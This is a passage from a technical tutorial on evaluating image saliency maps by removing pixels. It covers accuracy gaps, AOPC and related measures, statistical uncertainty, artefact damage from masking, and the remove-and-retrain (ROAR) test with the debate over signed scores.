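The gap at fraction $k$ is $G(k) = A_B(k) - A_T(k)$.

Replacing pixels in steps of 10 per cent requires 20 classifications per image: two for each of the nine intermediate fractions, one for the intact image and one for the fully replaced image. Both curves share the intact and the fully replaced image, so the gap is always zero at the two ends. If the filling is a single colour, all fully replaced images are identical and the network assigns them to the same class. With 1,000 equally common classes, accuracy on these images is 0.1 per cent.

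The area between the curves, $\int_0^1 G(k)\,dk$, is the average gap over all fractions. It can hide a reversal, since a gap of 20 points over the first half of the range and −20 points over the second gives an area of zero. The area also depends on where the tester stops removing pixels, so an area over the first half of the pixels is not comparable with one over the whole image.

Samek and colleagues introduced two measures of this kind in 2015, both based on the class score. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, uses only top-first removal:

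$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\big) \right\rangle$$

Here $k$ counts the regions removed so far, $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $f$ is the class score, and the angle brackets denote the average over images. AOPC is the average fall in the score, and a larger value indicates a better map. AOPC ignores the bottom of the ranking because Samek and colleagues were mainly interested in the highly relevant regions and did not mind how a map sorted the rest.

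Their other measure, the area between perturbation curves (ABPC), is the average difference between the bottom-first and top-first scores that they used to compare fillings. It equals the AOPC for top-first removal minus the AOPC for bottom-first removal.

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) proposed the same subtraction in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. They call it "symmetric relevance gain" and use the probability of the predicted class. They credit Samek and colleagues with a similar measure and say that later work had not taken it up, although Brocki and Chung had measured the area between two logit curves in 2023. Blücher and colleagues prefer the difference to either removal order alone because its results vary less across settings. Shah and colleagues use a similar difference, called DiffROAR, in a test that retrains the model.

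### Two gains over a random order

Let $A_R(k)$ be the accuracy after removing the same number of pixels in random order. Adding and subtracting it splits the gap in two:

$$G(k) = \big[A_R(k) - A_T(k)\big] + \big[A_B(k) - A_R(k)\big]$$

The left term, the gain at the top, is the extra accuracy lost by removing the pixels that the map ranks highest. The right term, the gain at the bottom, is the accuracy saved by removing the pixels it ranks lowest. Suppose a classifier is 80 per cent accurate on intact images and 50 per cent accurate after random removal, and a tester compares two maps with the same fraction of pixels removed.

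| | Accuracy, top-first | Accuracy, bottom-first | Gain at the top | Gain at the bottom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map P | 30% | 60% | 20 points | 10 points | 30 points |
| Map Q | 45% | 75% | 5 points | 25 points | 30 points |

Map P is better at identifying the pixels that matter. Map Q is barely better than chance at that, but it is very good at identifying pixels the network does not need. P is more useful for finding the cause of a wrong prediction, and Q for deciding how much of an image to discard. Both maps have a gap of 30 points, so a paper that reports only the gap gives readers no basis for choosing between them.

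The random baseline also limits how large each gain can be. Accuracy cannot fall below zero or rise above one, so the gain at the top is at most $A_R(k)$ and the gain at the bottom is at most $1 - A_R(k)$. Blücher and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, using 100 ImageNet photographs and 40 combinations of filling, superpixel size and network. When the random baseline was higher, the top-first curves of different methods tended to lie further apart (correlation 0.88) and their bottom-first curves closer together (−0.92). A filling that badly disrupts the network therefore makes it hard to tell maps apart by top-first removal.

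The zero filling in the experiments by Hsieh and colleagues is an example of this. Removing pixels in random order already lowered accuracy by 0.763 on their scale, so no map could gain more than 0.237 over random order when the highest-ranked pixels were removed. The gradient gained 0.06 in that test and 0.26 when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed. Grad-CAM gained nothing in the first test and 0.56 in the second, so its whole lead over the gradient came from the pixels it ranked lowest.

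Samek and colleagues plotted AOPC relative to a random order, so their main results show how much more the class score falls when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first than when pixels are removed at random. On SUN397, gradient maps did worse than random by this measure. Without a curve for removing the lowest-ranked pixels first, it is unclear what the gap would have been.

In a comparison on ImageNet, which method ranks first can depend on whether methods are scored by top-first removal or by the gap. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, introduced BiCAM, a method for vision transformers that keeps the negative contributions that earlier methods discard. They set the 196 patches of each image to zero one at a time, in both orders, and computed the area under each curve.

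| Method | Area, top-first (lower is better) | Area, bottom-first (higher is better) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.2053 | 0.4739 | 0.2685 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.1736 | 0.5140 | 0.3404 |
| AGCAM | 0.1607 | 0.5298 | 0.3691 |
| BiCAM | 0.1654 | 0.5478 | 0.3824 |

AGCAM, which weights the transformer's attention by gradients, is slightly better than BiCAM in top-first removal, by 0.005. BiCAM is better by 0.018 in bottom-first removal, which gives it the larger gap. A method with negative scores would be expected to have an advantage in bottom-first removal, because the patches it ranks lowest are supposed to count against the class, and removing them should help the network. Su and Luo report that BiCAM significantly outperforms every other method, but on ImageNet this can be true only of bottom-first removal and the gap. On two other sets of photographs, VOC and COCO,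 BiCAM had the best results in both orders.

On VOC, smoothing BiCAM's attention weights more strongly would have raised the gap from 0.463 to 0.490 but lowered the overlap between the maps and the objects' outlines from 0.370 to 0.206. The setting chosen for BiCAM has the smaller gap but the better overlap, which favours plausibility and gives up some measured faithfulness.

### Removing more than half of the image

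When up to 50 per cent of the pixels are replaced in each copy, the top-ranked and bottom-ranked sets don't overlap. Above 50 per cent, the two sets together cover the whole image, so they overlap by $2k - 1$, where $k$ is the share replaced in each copy. At 70 per cent, the same 40 per cent of the image has been replaced in both copies. The copies differ only because one keeps the lowest-ranked 30 per cent of the pixels and the other keeps the highest-ranked 30 per cent.

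For a linear class score, the overlap cancels in the subtraction, so the gap at fraction $k$ equals the gap at $1 - k$. This is why removing three pixels from each end in the earlier four-pixel example gave the same −0.15 as removing one. Fractions above one half therefore add no information. In a deep network the two halves usually differ, because at large fractions the network must classify the image from only the few pixels that remain. At small fractions, the gap depends on which pixels the network needs even when most of the image is present, and at large fractions on which few pixels are enough for a correct prediction.

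A separate test, called insertion, measures that second property. The tester starts from a blank image and adds the original pixels, beginning with the highest-ranked. If the blank image is also the filling, an image with the top 30 per cent inserted is identical to one with the bottom 70 per cent removed, so insertion produces the same images as bottom-first removal in reverse order. Many papers report the insertion score minus the score for top-first removal, which they call "deletion". This difference is the area between the curves, measured in class probability.

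### Positive, zero and negative gaps

A positive gap at fraction $k$ means that replacing the top-ranked pixels reduced accuracy more than replacing the bottom-ranked ones. The gap at $k$ depends on which pixels are in each group, not on their order within it. Shuffling the ranks within the top 10 per cent would not change the gap at 10 per cent, although it could change the gap at 5 per cent.

A gap of zero has several possible causes, and the two curves help to separate them:

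- If both curves are still near the accuracy on intact images, the tester has removed too little to affect the network, or the remaining pixels contain the same evidence.
- If both are near chance, the tester has removed so much that the order no longer matters.
- If both follow the random baseline somewhere between these extremes, the ranking is probably uninformative, or pixels with opposite effects are cancelling out.

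The curves can flatten near their lowest value well before all the pixels are removed. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that tests three maps of the same bird photograph, one of them random, by removing the highest-ranked pixels first. For all three, the network's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 once 30 per cent of the pixels were gone, and it hardly changed after that. An average over the whole range would mostly cover fractions at which little confidence was left to lose.

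Reversing a ranking swaps the two curves and flips the sign of the gap. A map with a large negative gap therefore still separates pixels that matter from pixels that don't, but ranks them in the wrong order for this filling. As in the linear example, this can happen to a correct gradient map if its top pixels already have the mean colour.

### Accuracy or the score of one class

A saliency map usually explains the logit of a single class, but accuracy depends on the logits of all classes. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, argue that accuracy can therefore misjudge even a correct ranking, and that testers should measure the class score instead. For example, a linear classifier with two classes might give logits of 5 for A (the true class) and 3.5 for B. Pixel $p$ contributes 3 to both logits, and pixel $q$ contributes +1 to A and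 −1 to B. Removing $p$ lowers A's logit more, but only removing $q$ changes the prediction to B.

| Removed | Logit of A | Logit of B | Prediction | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 3.5 | A | 0.82 |
| Pixel $p$ | 2 | 0.5 | A | 0.82 |
| Pixel $q$ | 4 | 4.5 | B | 0.38 |

A correct map for the logit of A ranks $p$ above $q$, because $p$ contributes 3 and $q$ contributes 1. Removing $p$ leaves the prediction unchanged and removing $q$ makes it wrong, so the accuracy gap for this image is −1, the worst possible value. The gap is $4 - 2 = 2$ if we use the logit of A instead of accuracy, and the map passes.

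Wang and Wang give a similar example with three classes. The logits are 3, 2.45 and 2.24, and the most important input for the winning class contributes 2 to that class but more to each of the other two. Setting that input to zero leaves logits of 1, 0 and 0, so the prediction stays the same. Setting the less important input to zero leaves 2, 2.45 and 2.24, so the prediction changes.

The map would still perform poorly in both examples if we measured the class probability instead. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so removing $p$ in the table's example leaves the probability of A unchanged. In the three-class example, zeroing the most important input raises the winning class's probability from 0.49 to 0.58. The argument therefore supports measuring the raw logit, which many papers that report a "class score" do not use.

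Whether it is wrong to fail the map on accuracy depends on the claim being tested. Shah and colleagues stated their assumption about pixels that matter to the prediction. Pixel $p$ does not matter to the choice between A and B, however large its contribution to A. Under that assumption, the mistake is to use one class's logit to explain a choice between two classes. A map of the difference $S_A - S_B$ would give $p$ a score of 0 and $q$ a score of 2, and it would pass the accuracy test. If the claim is only that the map describes one logit correctly, Wang and Wang are right that accuracy is the wrong measure.

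On real networks, accuracy and class probability have given nearly the same ranking of methods. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten kinds of map on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, using two vision transformers and averaging over black, mean-coloured and blurred fillings. For maps of the predicted class, the areas between the accuracy curves and between the probability curves ranked all ten in the same order on both networks. For maps of the true class, one pair of adjacent methods swapped places on each network, and the methods in each pair had close scores on at least one of the measures. On the network that cuts images into smaller patches, the areas for the predicted class ranged from 0.24 to 0.59 in accuracy and from 0.21 to 0.53 in probability. Schinagl and colleagues did not measure raw logits, so these results do not settle Wang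 and Wang's point about them.

The class score does not remove the other difficulties of the test either. Wang and Wang found that a VGG-16 network's accuracy and class score both fell faster when they removed pixels from ImageNet photographs in random order than when they followed the Grad-CAM ranking.

Accuracy still has practical advantages. For any network, a gap of 30 points means that it classified 30 more images per 100 correctly after bottom-first removal than after top-first removal. Logits have no fixed unit, and doubling them all doubles ABPC without changing any prediction. Accuracy also gives every image the same weight, whereas a few images with very large logit changes can dominate an average score. Its main drawback is that it is coarse, so a small but real difference between two maps may need many images to show up. Reporting both measures is safest because neither captures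 everything the other does. The logit shows whether the map describes the class it was made for, and accuracy shows whether that class's pixels decide the prediction.

### Order and size of the scores

The gap depends only on the order of the pixels. A map that scores three regions 10, 9 and 1 has the same gap as one that scores them 10, 2 and 1, although a reader would draw different conclusions about the middle region. Schinagl and colleagues use this property by treating the search for a good map as a sorting problem and training a network to produce maps with the best possible deletion and insertion results. With a few extra optimisation steps on each test image, their method had the largest gap of the ten. But they trained it on a smooth version of the test, so its gap is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same gap would be for a method not fitted to the test. They acknowledge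 that the two measures are only proxies for the quality of an explanation.

Wu and colleagues proposed a measure, called SaCo, that takes the size of the scores into account. They sort the pixels, divide them into equal groups (usually ten), and add up the saliency scores in each group to get $s_i$. Then they replace one group at a time with the mean colour of the image, restoring the others, and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Every pair of groups enters the formula

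$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|},$$

where group $i$ has the higher saliency, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is +1 if removing it lowers the probability at least as much as removing group $j$, and −1 otherwise. $F$ runs from −1 to 1 and averages zero for random scores.

Suppose removing the three regions above lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10, so the map ranks the last two in the wrong order. For the scores 10, 9 and 1, the differences between pairs are 1, 9 and 8. The difference for the misordered pair is subtracted, giving $(1 + 9 - 8)/18 = 0.11$. For the scores 10, 2 and 1, the result is $(8 + 9 - 1)/18 = 0.89$. The penalty is smaller for the second map because its scores for the two misordered regions are almost equal.

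SaCo uses the size of the saliency scores but only the order of their effects. If the falls in probability were 0.11, 0.09 and 0.10 instead, $F$ would be the same for both maps, even though scores of 10 and 1 would greatly exaggerate the difference in effect. Removing one group at a time also misses evidence that two groups share, because the network can still use the group that remains.

The score also depends on the number of groups. Averaged over three vision transformers on ImageNet, a method called Transformer Attribution scored 0.57 with five groups and 0.29 with twenty, while integrated gradients stayed between 0.16 and 0.18. A variant of relevance propagation scored higher than the attention-based method ATTCAT with five groups (0.46 versus 0.32) but lower with twenty (0.23 versus 0.36).

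Wu and colleagues defend their measure partly by arguing that older measures contradict each other. On three datasets, integrated gradients did best on every top-first measure they used and worst on the bottom-first one. They take this as a sign that the older measures are unreliable, but it could equally mean that integrated gradients identifies important pixels well and unimportant ones badly, like map P in the example above. They also found that some established methods did worse than random scores on the older measures. However, they tested those measures one removal order at a time and did not include the gap, which averages zero for a random order.

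Other measures test more directly whether the scores have the right magnitude. *FRInGe* reports one called infidelity, which adds noise to the image and compares the logit change predicted from the map with the actual change. This tests the scores against noise rather than the removal of pixels.

### Uncertainty over images

A gap measured on a sample of images is an estimate, and its error depends on how the two curves differ image by image. Let $b$ be the number of images that the network classifies correctly only after bottom-first removal, and $c$ the number it classifies correctly only after top-first removal. Images that it gets right or wrong both times cancel out, so the gap is $(b - c)/N$. Its standard error is

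$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

For map P, with accuracies of 30 and 60 per cent on 1,000 images, $b$ might be 350 and $c$ might be 50. The standard error is then 1.8 points, and a 95 per cent interval is roughly 30 ± 3.5 points. With 100 images in the same proportions, the interval is roughly 30 ± 11 points.

For an area or a class score, the bootstrap is more convenient. The tester computes one value per image, draws a new sample of the same size from these values with replacement, and averages it. After many repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the averages form the interval. The draws must be of whole images, because the points along one image's curve are not independent. Kakati and Puhan did this 10,000 times for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These are some of their results for the larger of two networks, with mean replacement and areas measured in logits:

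| Method | Gap | 95% interval | Images with a positive gap | Area, top-first | Area, bottom-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.04 | 50.8% | 6.02 | 6.03 |
| Gradient times input | −0.06 | −0.17 to 0.05 | 46.4% | 5.89 | 5.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.07 | 0.97 to 1.17 | 74.7% | 5.39 | 6.46 |
| MambaLRP | 3.72 | 3.62 to 3.81 | 99.7% | 4.00 | 7.72 |
| MambaLIFT | 3.81 | 3.71 to 3.91 | 99.8% | 3.85 | 7.66 |

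The random row helps check the procedure for bias, since an interval that excluded zero would suggest a problem. The negative gap for gradient times input is small and could be due to chance. SmoothGrad's average gap is clearly positive, but the gap is zero or negative for a quarter of the images, so the average doesn't guarantee a positive gap for any single map.

The intervals for MambaLIFT (Kakati and Puhan's own method) and MambaLRP (a version of relevance propagation) overlap, but a paired comparison still separates the two. Both methods were tested on the same photographs, and some photographs give large gaps with any good map. Subtracting one method's gap from the other's on each photograph removes this shared variation. The average difference is 0.09 in MambaLIFT's favor, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.16, which excludes zero. The lead comes from top-first removal, because MambaLRP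 has the better bottom-first area.

Such an interval covers only the choice of images. It does not include the effect of the filling, and MambaLIFT's lead disappeared when Kakati and Puhan filled with blur. It also assumes that nobody tuned the method on the test images. On the smaller network, MambaLIFT's gap ranged from 2.0 to 4.1 depending on its settings, and the gap for integrated gradients rose from 0.3 to 2.5 when noise replaced the mean colour as its baseline. Kakati and Puhan therefore chose the settings on 1,000 photographs and measured the final gap on 1,000 others. It was 4.16, slightly above the 4.10 they got while tuning, so tuning had not inflated the result.

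## Telling lost evidence from unfamiliar images by retraining

A network can misclassify a masked photograph because the mask covered the evidence for the correct class, or because the network fails on any image with flat patches, having seen none in training. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the second possibility as an objection in 2017. Researchers call such a difference between training and test images a distribution shift. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious the problem can be.

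"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet photographs after replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the mean colour. The network's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent on the intact photographs to 0.5 per cent on the altered ones. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels was therefore enough to classify most of the photographs, so lost evidence cannot explain why the original network's accuracy fell so far.

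### Evidence loss and artefact damage

As an illustration, suppose that every fall in accuracy is the sum of an evidence loss $E$, from covering what the network needs, and an artefact damage $D$, from making the image look unfamiliar. If $A_0$ is the accuracy on intact images, the falls for the two removal orders are

$$A_0 - A_T(k) = E_T + D_T, \qquad A_0 - A_B(k) = E_B + D_B,$$

and the accuracy gap is

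$$G(k) = (E_T - E_B) + (D_T - D_B).$$

The accuracy drop caused by unfamiliar images cancels out of the comparison only if it is the same for both masks. Suppose the loss of evidence alone lowers accuracy by 25 points when the top-ranked pixels are covered and by 5 points when the bottom-ranked ones are covered. The correct gap would then be 20 points.

| Damage, top mask | Damage, bottom mask | Fall, top-first | Fall, bottom-first | Gap |
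|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| 30 | 10 | 55 | 15 | 40 |
| 10 | 30 | 35 | 35 | 0 |

The same map can produce a gap twice the correct size or no gap at all. Real losses don't simply add up, because once artefacts have brought accuracy close to chance, losing evidence can hardly lower it further.

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, used this decomposition to estimate the damage without retraining. They masked each image a second time with the mask of another, randomly chosen image. They shifted this mask by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction because ImageNet objects tend to be near the centre. The borrowed mask has the same kind of holes but is unrelated to the image it covers, so the top and bottom versions should remove about the same amount of evidence. Any difference between their drops in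 accuracy therefore estimates $D_T - D_B$.

In the second row of the table, borrowed masks might lower accuracy by 42 and 22 points. The 20-point difference is the part of the gap that comes from damage. The bottom mask's damage cannot exceed the total 15-point drop in accuracy it causes, so the top mask's damage is at most $15 + 20 = 35$ points, and the evidence loss is between 20 and 55 points.

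Brocki and Chung applied this to a ResNet-50 network, measuring areas above the accuracy curves. With up to 20 per cent of the pixels replaced, the limits were tight enough to rank four gradient-based methods. All four beat a random order, and SmoothGrad ranked highest. They replaced pixels with a heavily blurred copy of the image, so the limits might be looser for mean replacement. They also had to assume that the artifacts from replacing pixels reduce accuracy equally wherever they occur in an image.

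### Why scattered holes do more damage than clustered ones

Two masks of equal size can affect a convolutional network very differently because its early layers respond to edges. Masking a tenth of a 224 by 224 image removes about 5,000 pixels. These have about 280 borders with intact pixels if they form a single square, but about 18,000 if they are scattered at random, and most of those 18,000 are small artificial edges.

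Wang and Wang found signs of this effect when they compared six saliency methods on ImageNet. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels first, using zeros in one experiment and random noise in another. Three methods that pick out isolated pixels, including the input gradient, always lowered the class score faster than three that pick out connected areas, including Grad-CAM. Removing pixels at random also lowered the score quickly at first.

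Removing isolated pixels might do more damage because those pixels are better chosen or because the holes are scattered. To separate these explanations, a second experiment replaced pixels in random order within the region of 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. These hybrid masks lowered accuracy and the class score faster than a random order over the whole image, which suggests that Grad-CAM had found an important region. They also lowered both faster than Grad-CAM's own order, so scattering the holes seems to do damage of its own.

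The lead over Grad-CAM was largest when about half of the region was gone, and it vanished as removed pixels filled the region. This would be expected if the borders between missing and remaining pixels cause the damage, because when a share $p$ of a region's pixels is missing at random, the number of borders is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which peaks at one half. Wang and Wang caution that location, scatter and the number of pixels cannot be varied entirely independently.

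Comparing a map with a random order does not solve the problem, because random masks also make images unfamiliar, probably more than most masks do. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that if replacing pixels only removed information, random removal should be the weakest strategy on average. When it beats a reasonable map, the holes have probably added something that disrupts the network's predictions. The accuracy gap is partly protected from this effect at 50 per cent removal, where the top and bottom masks are exact complements and have the same borders. At other fractions, one mask may be much more scattered than the other.

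Removing large patches also distorts predictions. When Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, a ResNet-50 network's predictions shifted from the correct class towards a few unrelated ones, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. In one example, the network classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. By the time a quarter of an image was black, the new predictions had little to do with its content. This happened quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first.

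Damage on this scale can hide the differences between maps. Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked regions of four LIME explanations: one for the ResNet under test, one for the same design trained from a different random start, one for a different type of network, and one made at random. All four removals changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish the real explanation from the random one.

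### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test in which the network being tested has trained on images with pixels removed. The test, remove and retrain (ROAR), starts with a trained ResNet-50 network and a saliency map for every training and test image. The tester replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the mean of each colour channel, trains a new network from a random start on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy is supposed to indicate a better map.

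They used ImageNet, Food101 and Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, and removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels in each image. The 18 rankings and two removal orders brought the total to 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all, to average out the differences between training runs.

First they checked the idea on artificial data in which they knew the informative features. Each example consists of 16 numbers,

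$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

and the label depends on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four of the numbers depend on $z$. The term $\eta$ is noise that all 16 share, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is independent noise. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. With retraining, it did not fall until 75 per cent of the features were gone and only the four informative ones remained.

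On photographs, three basic methods seemed to work without retraining, but did worse than a random order after the network was retrained. These were the input gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals. The following accuracies are for ImageNet with 90 per cent of the pixels removed. The last column is the accuracy gap for retrained networks, which is similar to Shah and colleagues' DiffROAR.

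| Ranking | Top-first (%) | Bottom-first (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 | 0.07 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 65.79 | −0.15 |
| Input gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 | 0.88 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 | 2.18 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 | 52.16 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 | 42.97 |

Like SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad start from gradient maps of noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these maps, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues judged these two methods far better than everything else they tested. Ordinary SmoothGrad was often worse than a single gradient map, though it takes 15 times as many gradient computations.

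Hooker and colleagues sorted the basic maps by signed score. For the input gradient, removing the top 90 per cent therefore left the pixels with the most negative derivatives, which also strongly influence the output. When they squared the scores first, which gives the same order as sorting by magnitude, all three basic methods did better than random, but only slightly. Squaring lowered the accuracy for guided backpropagation by 8.43 points. The finding that gradient maps are worse than random therefore does not apply to maps sorted by magnitude, as in the usual occlusion test.

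Removing pixels in signed order can leave much of the useful evidence in the image. With SmoothGrad on Food101, networks trained on only the top-ranked tenth of the pixels reached 83.30 per cent accuracy, and those trained on only the bottom-ranked tenth reached 83.14 per cent, both close to the 84.54 per cent for intact photographs.

Hooker and colleagues also tried bottom-first removal, which they called keep and retrain, and found that it distinguished poorly between methods. With 30 per cent of the ImageNet pixels left, accuracy was between about 68 and 73 per cent for all the saliency methods. When they removed the top 70 per cent instead, accuracy ranged from 29 to about 72 per cent.

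Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first does, however, reveal a weakness in the two winning methods. When only the top-ranked 10 per cent of pixels were left, a new network trained on them was no more accurate with SmoothGrad-Squared than with a random order (63.25 against 63.60 per cent), and ten points less accurate with VarGrad. The two methods' large gaps come entirely from removing the highest-ranked pixels first, because they did find the pixels whose removal lowers accuracy most.

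### Rankings made without the model

A map can have a positive gap even if it contains no information from the model. Objects in ImageNet tend to be near the centre, so a map that ranks pixels by their distance from the centre could well have a positive gap for any decent classifier. Showing that a map beats a random order would not rule this out.

For this reason Hooker and colleagues included a Sobel filter, a formula that gives high scores to edges and ignores the network. At 90 per cent removal, none of the three basic methods beat it on any of the three datasets in the top-first test. After retraining, the filter's own gap ranged from −1.7 to 0.5 points across the three datasets and five removal fractions, so a preference for edges cannot explain SmoothGrad-Squared's 52-point gap.

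This result does not apply to a network that has not been retrained. Retraining may have hidden the importance of edges, since a new network can learn to recognise outlines from the pattern of removed pixels. In an ordinary occlusion test, the tester has to measure the accuracy gap for an edge filter separately and credit the saliency method only with any gap beyond that. *READ* (2026), which replaces parts of video clips with the clip's mean, reports results for a centre map as well as a random one for the same purpose.

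A random order can still reveal when one side of the test has stopped working. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested two versions of Grad-CAM on 200 photographs of crop leaves. In top-first removal, where a smaller area is better, they scored 0.356 and 0.340, both worse than random removal at 0.225. The paper attributes this to the leaf filling most of the frame and the signs of disease being spread across it, so the network can do without any one compact region. If the random order removed small scattered pieces, artefact damage would produce the same result. The paper treats insertion as more reliable, and there the maps did beat the random order.

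### Is the retrained network evidence about the original?

The most serious objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one the map describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, either those pixels were not useful to the original network, or other pixels contain the same information.

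Suppose again that a network recognises cows by the grass around them, and a faithful map ranks the grass highest. After the tester removes the grass, a new network learns to recognise the cows themselves, which the original network ignored. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the map a low score, even though it was right about the original network. In the terms of Shah and colleagues' two claims about gradients, retraining tests whether pixels are discriminative for the task, not whether the original network's prediction depends on them.

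The artificial data contain a similar case. The 12 features that do not depend on $z$ still contain the shared noise $\eta$, which is about ten times as large as the signal. A linear model normally gives these features some weight because they help cancel the noise in the other four. Removing them leaves more of that noise in the model's output, so accuracy falls. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model depended on the "uninformative" features. A retrained model can cancel the noise by combining the four informative features, so it hardly needs the other 12. Which result is correct depends on whether the question is about the model or the data.

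Redundant evidence can hide a pixel's importance here, as in the ordinary test, and a retrained network can also learn to use evidence that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues tested removing five different fractions of the pixels, partly to catch the sudden drop in accuracy when the last of the redundant evidence is gone. They also warn against using ROAR on models that ignore some redundant features, such as very simple decision trees, unless the tester computes new maps after each round of retraining. Otherwise, a random ranking can beat the best possible one.

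Photographs are also redundant at a small scale, because neighbouring pixels have similar colours. A retrained network can learn to use the surrounding pixels to compensate for small scattered holes, but a large hole removes those pixels as well. Retraining may therefore reverse the bias of the ordinary test and favour maps that remove connected areas. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels that were more spread out.

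Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, found more direct evidence for this bias. They ran ROAR on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps did best, slightly ahead of Zhang and colleagues' own detailed maps. They suspected smoothness was the reason, and when they blurred their own maps, the difference disappeared. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, so at least a small part of a good ROAR result can come from clustering alone.

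### The dispute over signed scores

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that ROAR misjudges signed maps because removing the highest-scored pixels first leaves the most negative ones in place, and these can then become more informative.

The same stroke can appear in handwritten ones and sevens. In a one, it is evidence for the class, so it ranks high and the tester removes it. In a seven, it is evidence against the class, so it gets a negative score and stays. If 60 ones and 40 sevens originally had the stroke, 40 per cent of the images with it were sevens, but after the removal every image that still has it is a seven. A new network can learn this rule and classify the sevens correctly, although the stroke was originally evidence against that class. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result for features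 that several classes share.

If the map explains the probability instead of the logit, a pixel can get a negative score without being evidence against the class. For example, a pixel that raises the correct class's logit by 1 and every other logit by 2 lowers the correct class's probability. Parts of the object itself can therefore get negative scores and remain in the image after the removal.

They recommend sorting by magnitude or, preferably, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, which is the keep-and-retrain test that Hooker and colleagues had dismissed. In the extended version (2025), Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison was unfair because it mixed signed maps with squared ones. Only the signed maps did badly in ROAR, for the reason above, and this made ROAR look better at separating methods than it was. Hooker and colleagues' results support this reply.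 With 90 per cent of the pixels removed on ImageNet, the best and worst of the three basic signed methods were 3.6 points apart in ROAR and 3.4 in keep and retrain.

Cai and colleagues repeated both tests on three sets of small images, averaging the results of five training runs. The following gaps, in percentage points, are calculated from their accuracies with 90 per cent of the pixels removed.

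| Images | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 5.45 | 8.04 | 1.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.47 | −0.71 | 4.32 |
| STL-10 | −1.74 | −3.14 | 11.33 |

The gap for integrated gradients on MNIST is small because both accuracies are high. The top-ranked tenth of the pixels alone gave 98.99 per cent and the bottom-ranked tenth alone gave 97.02 per cent, against 99.04 per cent for intact digits. The map was the worst of the three on Hooker and colleagues' test but the best on the keep-and-retrain test. The extended version recommends reading the two tests together and expecting higher accuracy from retrained networks when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first, which is a positive gap. It suggests that a negative gap may mean the map has the signs wrong.

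Keep and retrain ranked integrated gradients first on all three datasets, and Cai and colleagues regard this as a sign that the test works, because there are theoretical reasons to prefer that method. The argument is partly circular, since a ranking used to justify the test cannot also count as evidence for integrated gradients. The comparison also favoured integrated gradients in two other ways. Removed pixels were filled with the same baseline that the method uses, which makes its values exactly right when the score is linear. For the two rival methods, pixels were ranked by the sign of a raw gradient, which does not show whether a pixel supports the class.

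### Retraining less, or only once

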